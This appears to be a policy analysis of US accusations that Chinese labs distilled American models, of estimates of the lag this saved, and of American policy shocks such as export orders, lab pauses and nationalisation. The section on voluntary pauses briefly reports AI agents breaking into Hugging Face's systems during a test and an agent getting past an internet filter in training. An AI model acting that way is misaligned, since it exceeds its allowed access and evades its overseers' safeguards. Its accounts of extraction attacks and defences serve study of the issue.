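American companies and agencies have accused eight Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, on a larger scale than any published experiment. The evidence that these developers collected the models' answers in bulk is fairly good, although most of it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. How much the answers helped is far less certain. According to several published estimates, Chinese developers would lag roughly twice as far behind without distillation, but most of these estimates are based on one calculation by the Institute for Progress.

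### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of training their own models on its answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after the success of R1.

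Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that in June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the two parties on the Senate Banking Committee. This time it accused operators linked to Alibaba. In a longer report on 10 September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

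The table gives Anthropic's counts, with the June figures from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. An exchange is one request to Claude and its reply.

| Accusation | Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
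| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The September counts for these four companies add up to about 190 million, which is consistent with the Hindustan Times total of more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months.

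The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed more than 2 million a day after 5 June. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may instead have found accounts that it had missed in June.

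Two days before the September report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and covers distillation of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

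### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. In February, Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a laboratory through network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's records. But OpenAI complained about DeepSeek separately, and Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. That last sign is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also pick up such phrases from the public web.

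Showing what the companies did with the answers is harder. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, so this alone is weak evidence of distillation. The content of the requests is better evidence. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, a pattern with few uses other than building a training set.

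Anthropic goes further about Alibaba and says Claude's answers went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic may have seen some of this directly, because Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to build training infrastructure and RL environments. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on the replies. Some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

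The count of 151 million exchanges may overstate the amount of training data collected. An agent may send a hundred requests in the course of one programming task, and at that rate 151 million exchanges would amount to about 1.5 million tasks. For comparison, DeepSeek's small student models learned from about 800,000 examples and Olmo 3 from 2.25 million. Some of the exchanges were also engineering work that produced no training data. However, Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than these gave a significant improvement in its own distillation experiments.

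The agencies' advisory adds less than its authority suggests. For each company, it lists the American models involved and the skills taken from them, but gives no evidence. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic, which shares its findings with the authorities, so their agreement with Anthropic cannot be treated as independent confirmation.

Some of the dates are also wrong or at least badly explained. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, a month after R1 and two months after V3. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those versions. But the list cannot show that DeepSeek needed these American models for the results that made it famous.

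The advisory also says that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so the data could have entered only the last stages of training. Anthropic's report mentions a single distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. In that case, according to Infobae, Zhipu tried to distil Fable, found it too well defended and turned to an older Claude model. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot, but the advisory is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report.

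### Interests and replies

Anthropic sells a product that cheap Chinese models compete with, and it has long campaigned for export controls. In its February statement, it argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are so close to American ones because of talented researchers, loopholes in the controls and distillation. In a memo on the dispute, Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic used the February accusations to argue for chip controls.

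Investors are another audience for Anthropic's claims. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its lead, since existing export controls do not cover distillation. A company preparing to sell shares would rather tell investors that its rivals copied its products than that they caught up on their own. This incentive is a reason to treat Anthropic's claims about the effect of distillation more cautiously than its counts of traffic on its own servers, though it does not make those counts false.

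Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba did not respond in June to a request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic added SenseTime to its own list in September. Zhipu did not immediately answer Reuters' questions in October.

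China's Commerce Ministry has replied more directly, saying that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian is right that distillation is common, but this does not rebut the charge, because Anthropic accepts the method and objects to its use without permission. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think it unethical to train on American models, since American laboratories built those models on data they took freely from the internet.

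### One calculation behind most of the estimates

To estimate what distillation is worth, one has to know how far behind Chinese models would be without it. Nobody can observe that, so the Institute for Progress started from compute. An article of December 2026 in ChinaTalk describes its reasoning:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
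2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead.
3. Experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1 suggest that distillation wins back about 6.5 months of this, or half.

The first two steps are the lag formula used earlier for compute deficits, L = ln R / ln g. A lag of 13 months at a ratio of 16 implies that g, the yearly growth in effective compute, is about 13, which is close to the 15 that the usual estimates give. 80,000 Hours adds that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same result in another unit. Four times the chips would reduce the ratio from 16 to 4, and

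ln 4 / ln 13 ≈ 0.54 years ≈ 6.5 months

The result depends heavily on the first two steps. The table shows the lag that other ratios and growth rates would produce, and how much distillation and all other factors would have to explain if the actual lag is 6.5 months.

| Compute ratio | g | Expected lag (months) | Left to explain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, China against the rest of the world in early 2026 | 13 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
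| 11, the same comparison for late 2026 | 13 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| 16, leading laboratories | 13 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 16, leading laboratories | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |

The institute reasonably compares laboratories instead of countries, because laboratories train the models. But the Chinese models of mid-2026 came from research done in 2025 and early 2026, when the gap in compute was smaller than it is now. If g is nearer 50, as Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency implies, a 16-fold deficit leaves only two months unexplained.

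The third step is the least certain, because DeepSeek's small student models probably gained more from their teacher than a flagship model that already reasons well would. Epoch AI's upper limit for the saving in the Olmo 3 project is a factor of six, which is consistent with a factor of four but does not show that the true figure is close to four.

Efficient Chinese methods and models tuned to familiar tests could also help explain why the measured lag is shorter than expected. Håvard Tveit Ihle found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests. If that is the true lag, distillation and Chinese efficiency together would account for the three to five months between it and the expected 13.

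### Are the estimates independent?

ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the United States at all. It adds the institute's 6.5 months for distillation to Epoch AI's figure for the average lag, seven months. The result is close to the institute's 13 months because it is partly based on the institute's work, so it does not confirm that figure. 80,000 Hours also takes its figure from the institute.

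The author differs from the institute on what to count, and prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A laboratory that trails by a few months can also buy training data and RL environments after their price has fallen, read about methods that already work, or receive stolen secrets. The author therefore suspects that the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months. American laboratories also hold back finished models for a while, which the author estimates adds two months to the true lead. Including those months would raise the figure to 15 or 16 months.

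The compute calculation supports the same conclusion, because it leaves out any delay in getting new methods. Adding the six-month delay from the earlier example would increase the deficit from 16-fold to almost 28-fold and the expected lag to more than 15 months. So if the institute's inputs are right, China would lag by about 13 months if it could not distil but could still copy in other ways, and by longer if it could not copy at all.

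Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper puts the present gap at three to six months, so it could grow to somewhat less than six to 12 months. The newspaper doesn't say how he reached his estimate, which may be a separate judgement or another use of the same calculation. Agreement among these figures is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

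### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

In April 2026, Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee in written testimony that distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese laboratories' progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine.

The exchange counts give him some support. MiniMax accounted for about 13 of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation, yet no MiniMax model was the first from China to match any of the American records on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's K3 was the strongest Chinese model of the summer, although Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot. If more distillation reliably produced better models, the labs with the most exchanges should have had the best models. This is a rough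 test, because the counts cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic found, and the first few million examples may matter much more than the rest.

Distillation also cannot replace a laboratory's own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert has observed that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a strong student model worse, so the benefit of distillation is likely to vary a lot across laboratories and skills.

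Agentic coding probably benefits most from distillation. According to ChinaTalk, it is where Chinese laboratories have relied most on American models and where they come closest to matching them. K3's uneven results fit this pattern. But coding also earns money and is easy to check by computer, so Chinese laboratories would have concentrated on it anyway.

The evidence therefore does not support the American agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes three ways China has tried to get around American controls. The first is to obtain more computing power by smuggling chips or using foreign ones remotely. Distillation also requires chips, since a laboratory without them could do little with the answers it collected.

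### The defences of autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had made Claude much harder to distil. The amount of reasoning text distillers obtained was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its filters wrongly blocked fewer than one request in a thousand. OpenAI reports a similar improvement. Testers it asked to recover its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, according to ChinaTalk.

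Anthropic may lose about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result, Hindustan Times reports. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. The defences also affect legitimate customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude doesn't answer, and several developers have had to change their software, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A company would hardly accept such costs over a problem it had invented, though it might if it overestimated the problem or wanted government support.

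The reduction of 90 to 99 percent comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, which leave out anything the company fails to detect. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Uren (2026) was already pessimistic in July, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

Even a real reduction of 99 percent might leave enough data to be useful. If the four companies in the September table continued at the same scale, 1 percent of their 190 million exchanges would be 1.9 million in three months. DeepSeek's student models needed fewer than half as many examples. This is only a comparison of scale, because Anthropic measures the reduction in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. The defences also protect some skills better than others. Claude's customers have to see the code it writes and the actions it takes on their computers, which are valuable for training coding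 agents. Laboratories also keep the data they have already collected, although it loses value as American models improve.

### What should happen by mid-2027

If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by 6.5 months, and the defences end distillation completely in October 2026, the lag should then rise from about 6.5 months towards 13. The rise would take time, because a lag grows by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. For the lag to double by 1 July 2027, Chinese progress would have to fall to about a quarter of the American pace. At half the American pace, the lag would reach about 11 months by that date and 13 towards the end of 2027.

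If Chinese models lagged by 11 months, the best one in July 2027 would match the American frontier of August 2026. On Epoch AI's index, that frontier was between the 162 points Claude Fable 5 scored in June and the 169 GPT-6 Astra scored in September. If the lag stayed at seven months, the best Chinese model should score at least 174, the record Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026.

A score below 165 would be good evidence for the high estimates, while a score of 174 would be good evidence that they are too high or that the defences don't work. Anything in between would be hard to interpret. Moonshot's trend before the new defences already leads to only about 171 by July 2027, because American models improved unusually fast in the autumn. The rule on rented chips, which took effect within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, may also delay Chinese models. If the lag grows, outsiders will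 have trouble telling which measure caused it. Comparing companies is one way to separate the effects, since the chip rule should hurt those that rent most of their compute, while the defences should hurt those that distilled most.

Zhipu may be an early case of a lab slowed by defences against distillation. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Reuters' sources blame the defences for part of the delay to Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5.

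### Does distillation help a laboratory to overtake?

Distillation could help a laboratory get near the frontier with less compute and put the savings into research, but it saves less as the student approaches its teacher. A laboratory with a sixteenth of its rival's compute would still be behind after a discovery worth a tenfold increase in compute. If distillation had first reduced the deficit to fourfold, the same discovery would put it ahead. But that fourfold benefit would probably have shrunk by the time the laboratory was close enough to overtake its rival.

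Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, translated by Hindustan Times, his reason was that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap with the frontier, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass" it. A laboratory that copies answers gets less practice in creating difficult training tasks and running large-scale RL. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories add that using AI models to build their own successors may require sophisticated infrastructure that distillers lack.

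Zhang admitted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is the closest thing to a real test of how a Chinese lab would do without distillation, and it suggests that distillation does matter. But it doesn't show how many months ByteDance lost, and a company that changes its methods may lose time for other reasons. ByteDance can also tolerate falling behind because it has other sources of income, which the start-ups cannot easily do. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and customers would soon notice if a model fell behind its Chinese competitors.

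American companies and agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation, yet those two laboratories have produced most of the Chinese methods that other developers use. The record so far therefore does not suggest that distilling destroys a laboratory's ability to do research, but it does affect whether a later lead would come from research alone. If Claude helped to write the environments in which a Qwen model learned, as Anthropic's account of Alibaba implies, then some of that model's training material came from an American model, even if none of its example answers did. Alibaba could remove this dependence only by rebuilding the environments and training a new model from scratch.

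Of the eight main Chinese developers, only ByteDance and Tencent are missing from both Anthropic's list and the agencies' list. Their absence does not prove that they never distilled, and ByteDance's stated ban on using American outputs is recent. But with that ban, its money and its large research staff, ByteDance could most easily convince outsiders that a lead was its own work. Its models are also further from the frontier than if it had kept distilling.

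## Nationalisation and other shocks from American policy

The American government has not nationalised any frontier AI laboratory. By early December 2026 there were proposals for it to take shares in laboratories, license their models or slow their research, but Congress had passed none of them into law. Such policies would change the speed of American progress, which most forecasts extend from past trends. Chinese laboratories would need years to close a seven-month gap if they gained only through slightly better research, but could close it in 14 months if American laboratories slowed to half speed.

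### Forms of control

The most advanced proposals for government ownership would change little. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. OpenAI has discussed a government stake of 5 percent, while Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks by July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The likely model is the government's purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. A stake on those terms would give the government a share of the profits but no control over research.

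Some people want to go much further and nationalise AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both public ownership and central management, and notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for them. The two disagree mostly about power inside the United States, not about the lead over China.

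The government can also direct a laboratory's work without owning it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and fill them before other orders. A laboratory might therefore have to give a military project computing time meant for customers. Congress wrote the law with goods such as steel in mind, so it is less clear whether the president could force a company to develop a model against its will.

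Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a merged national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that the government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the laboratories to join more or less voluntarily rather than be seized, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's with its contractors, and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that a start-up could not protect such models from Chinese spies and should not decide alone how to use them.

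In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation. They were unsure whether it would help or harm security or the West's position in the race with China. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that the government will more likely gain control by combining several lesser powers over private laboratories than by merging the laboratories or taking them over.

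Laboratories themselves are now asking for licensing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a limit on how quickly new models may help to build their successors. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups cannot. Trump has said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Under the present administration, a long compulsory slowdown would therefore probably happen only after a serious accident, but a new president will take office in January 2029.

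### The June order and the Pentagon dispute

The US government has already taken a frontier model off the market, though only indirectly and for less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). It did not demand a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

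This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said that the government was worried about a way to get round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, but had not provided detailed written support for its position. The order ended on 30 June, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, so it lasted 18 days.

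The order barely lowered the public frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only one point below Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and at least 5 points ahead of every Chinese model. The overall frontier did not change, because Anthropic still had the models. Its non-citizen researchers lost access to them for 18 days, which was probably too short to slow its work much.

The case matters more as a precedent. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government up to a month to examine their models before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Officials then used existing export powers to stop two models already in use, without waiting for that process or for a new law. They could do the same to several laboratories at once, and for longer.

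Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They advise such countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so repeated orders could bring them customers and money for research, even if each order were brief.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the government blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to mobilenet.cz's *Horší než zbraň hromadného ničení. Některé modely Anthropicu jsou omezeny*. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June restrictions. This does not show that the dispute caused the restrictions, since the reported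 concern in June was a security flaw.

Anthropic lost government business when it was blacklisted, but it kept its chips and researchers, and in November it set a record on the Epoch index. Such a dispute would threaten the American lead only if the government also restricted the company's research. The lead would shrink most if that company were far ahead of the other American laboratories.

### Pauses the laboratories chose

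In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

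In September one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any work in which those models use tools. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

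The American frontier kept rising anyway. Between early September and 9 November, the record on the Epoch index rose by 5 points, nearly twice as fast as the trend since 2024. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A pause in training mostly delays models that would have appeared months later, so the November scores do not reflect its full effect. But as long as several American laboratories are close to the frontier, one can stop without setting the country back much.

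On 30 November, Anthropic announced a further delay, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

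The postponement may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Moving staff could slow Anthropic more. Dozens of engineers have left capability work for safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

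Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check either date, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start, and Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The company has strong financial reasons not to wait long. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that it has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. A voluntary pause long enough to lose the lead to China is therefore unlikely.

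### What a merged project would change

A government that merged the laboratories would give the combined project more compute than any of them has now. Suppose four equal laboratories pooled their chips. By the earlier lag formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, this would be worth

ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years ≈ 6 months

The project would gain these six months once and then improve at the old pace unless the extra chips also sped up its research, which Parrack thinks they would. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so four merged laboratories would work about twice as fast as one. The six-month gain and the doubled speed both assume that the project could connect the chips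 and use them as efficiently as the separate companies do.

Losing competition would hurt the project. OpenAI's pauses did the country little harm because Anthropic and Google kept going, but if a single project paused, no other American laboratory would continue the work. It might also commit to the wrong method, with no rival to prove it wrong. Laboratories that no longer had to race one another could be more careful, which would be good for safety but would reduce the lead further if Chinese laboratories did not also slow down.

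The departure of foreign-born researchers would also shrink the lead. Secret government work normally requires a security clearance, which foreign citizens can rarely get, and the June order showed that a rule aimed at foreigners can apply to a laboratory's own staff. More than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, though many are surely American citizens by now, so such a rule would exclude only some of them. Losing these researchers would hurt the American project wherever they went, and would help Chinese laboratories if they went to China.

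Tighter security would protect the lead, which a thief could erase overnight by copying the best model's weights. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND finding that the laboratories were not on course to withstand a foreign state's spies and would probably need help. The government could help without merging the laboratories. Anthropic has started training sensitive models on isolated clusters and says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A merged project would have fewer sites to defend, but a single theft there would give away more.

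Reorganisation would delay research, because the new project would have to choose among competing designs, combine incompatible software and decide whose managers are in charge. A six-month halt to frontier work would cancel the one-time gain from pooling four laboratories' chips. The government could avoid most of the delay by leaving the companies separate and directing only part of their work, but it would then lose most of the benefit of pooling.

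Ending public access to American models would deprive Chinese laboratories of models they learn from. It would protect the actual American lead while making Chinese models look stronger in public rankings.

A matching Chinese programme is probably the largest danger. China's compute is divided among at least eight major developers, so a merger could help it as much as it would help the United States. If four equal Chinese laboratories merged and the American ones did not, a seven-month American lead would shrink to about one month by the same formula. Among the main objections to his argument, Parrack lists the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States cannot.

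Chinese laboratories would have trouble combining their computing power if they merged. Some use Nvidia chips and others Huawei's, and much of the capacity they rent is scattered across foreign data centres that cannot easily work together on one training run. Beijing could also merge them without waiting for Washington, so an American merger adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes a Chinese one more likely. It probably would if Beijing saw the American merger as a military programme.

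A merger of the American laboratories could extend the American lead by half a year or more if it pooled chips quickly and provoked no response, but a slow merger that drove away researchers and prompted a Chinese programme could lose most of that lead. Security is a better reason for a merger than speed, but the government could provide much of that security to private laboratories.

### The cost of a slowdown

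The simplest shock is a policy that makes all American laboratories slower. Suppose the lead is seven months, American progress runs at half speed for a year and Chinese progress does not slow. American laboratories then make six months' worth of normal progress while Chinese laboratories make 12, and the lead becomes

7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month

This overstates the loss if Chinese laboratories depend on American work. On the estimate that they would trail by 13 to 14 months without following, fast-following closes nearly half of the distance between what they could do alone and what American laboratories have done. If the American frontier is six months lower than it would have been, following brings them about three months less. Let f be the share of an American delay that passes to China in this way:

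f = months gained by following / lag without following

If American laboratories lose six months of progress, their lead then shrinks by 6 × (1 − f) months. The table compares three values for how much a Chinese laboratory gains from following American ones, each consistent with a present lag of seven months.

| Months gained by following | f | Lead after a year at half speed (months) | Time at half speed until China draws level (months) |
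|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 6.5 | 0.48 | 3.9 | 27 |

The 6.5 months in the last row are uncertain, and the table assumes that following always closes the same share of the distance. In practice, Chinese laboratories could rely for a while on data they have already collected, so if an American slowdown is short, their own might come too late to help.

Qian quotes Amodei as saying that pacing, his term for a deliberate slowdown, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. The arithmetic is right if China does not slow down, but the limit is too strict if American progress also speeds up China's, because giving up seven months of progress would then erase only part of a seven-month lead.

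*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But even in the generous version, in the last row of the table, an extra year would use up about 6 months of the 7-month lead, and two extra years would put China well ahead.

Amodei also wants to widen the lead first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that stricter chip controls and an end to large-scale distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in both measures. If Chinese laboratories can no longer follow American ones, their lag grows, but an American slowdown no longer slows them. They draw level once American laboratories have given up 13.5 months of progress, whether they start 13.5 months behind and cannot follow, or start seven months behind and follow as in the last row. Better defences against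 distillation would therefore make the lead larger at the start of a slowdown without letting American laboratories slow down for longer before losing it. Chip controls could allow a longer slowdown, because they can slow China's own research.

People disagree about how much of its lead the United States should give up by slowing down. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the lead is far shorter than that, he wants an agreement with China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

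### Limits on compute and waiting periods

The proposed laws would all slow progress indirectly, by restricting something that laboratories use, such as compute or the help of their own models. ChinaTalk predicts that such restrictions would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because every further step in capability takes several times as much compute. A laboratory can therefore lose a large share of its compute and fall back only a little.

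Under the lag formula, halving a laboratory's compute while the rest of the field keeps growing as before sets it back once, by about three months. The formula leaves out the effect on discovery. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a laboratory with half the compute works at about 70 percent of the speed and loses 3.6 months in every year that the limit lasts. The two estimates nearly agree after one year, but after three years the first is still three months and the second is almost 11. If China does not slow, the laboratory would keep a seven-month lead under the first estimate and lose it under the second.

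Parrack is more optimistic because he regards compute as the real American advantage, which he puts at about nine to one for the two countries as a whole. If Chinese models caught up, American laboratories could match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips and then pull ahead by using more. That argument depends on the government lifting the limit in time. It also depends on the export controls, since a slowdown would give China longer to obtain chips.

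Amodei's main proposal would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model that significantly advances the frontier could be used to improve future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a real law would probably have less effect. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it stayed in force throughout, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

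On these figures, a seven-month lead would survive the proposed waiting period, though the wait could use up more than half of the lead. But both the delays and the lead are uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions, and a five-month lead would leave almost no margin.

For China to close a seven-month gap and take first place by December 2031, a half-speed policy would have to begin by October 2030 if China does not slow at all, or by September 2029 if following is worth 6.5 months. A policy that a new president introduced in early 2029 would meet both dates. The American laboratories would also have to stay behind for six months after China passed them, although by then the government would have an obvious reason to let them speed up.

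A Chinese lead gained in this way would not count as a lead through research alone. In the half-speed example, the Chinese model that draws level is still at least seven months behind the earlier American trend. American slowdowns therefore raise the probability of a Chinese lead by any route much more than the probability of a lead through research alone. Nationalisation could also make a lead through research alone more likely in two ways. Researchers who moved from America without bringing secrets could make new discoveries in Chinese laboratories, and a merged Chinese programme could run far more of its own experiments.

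### Delayed releases

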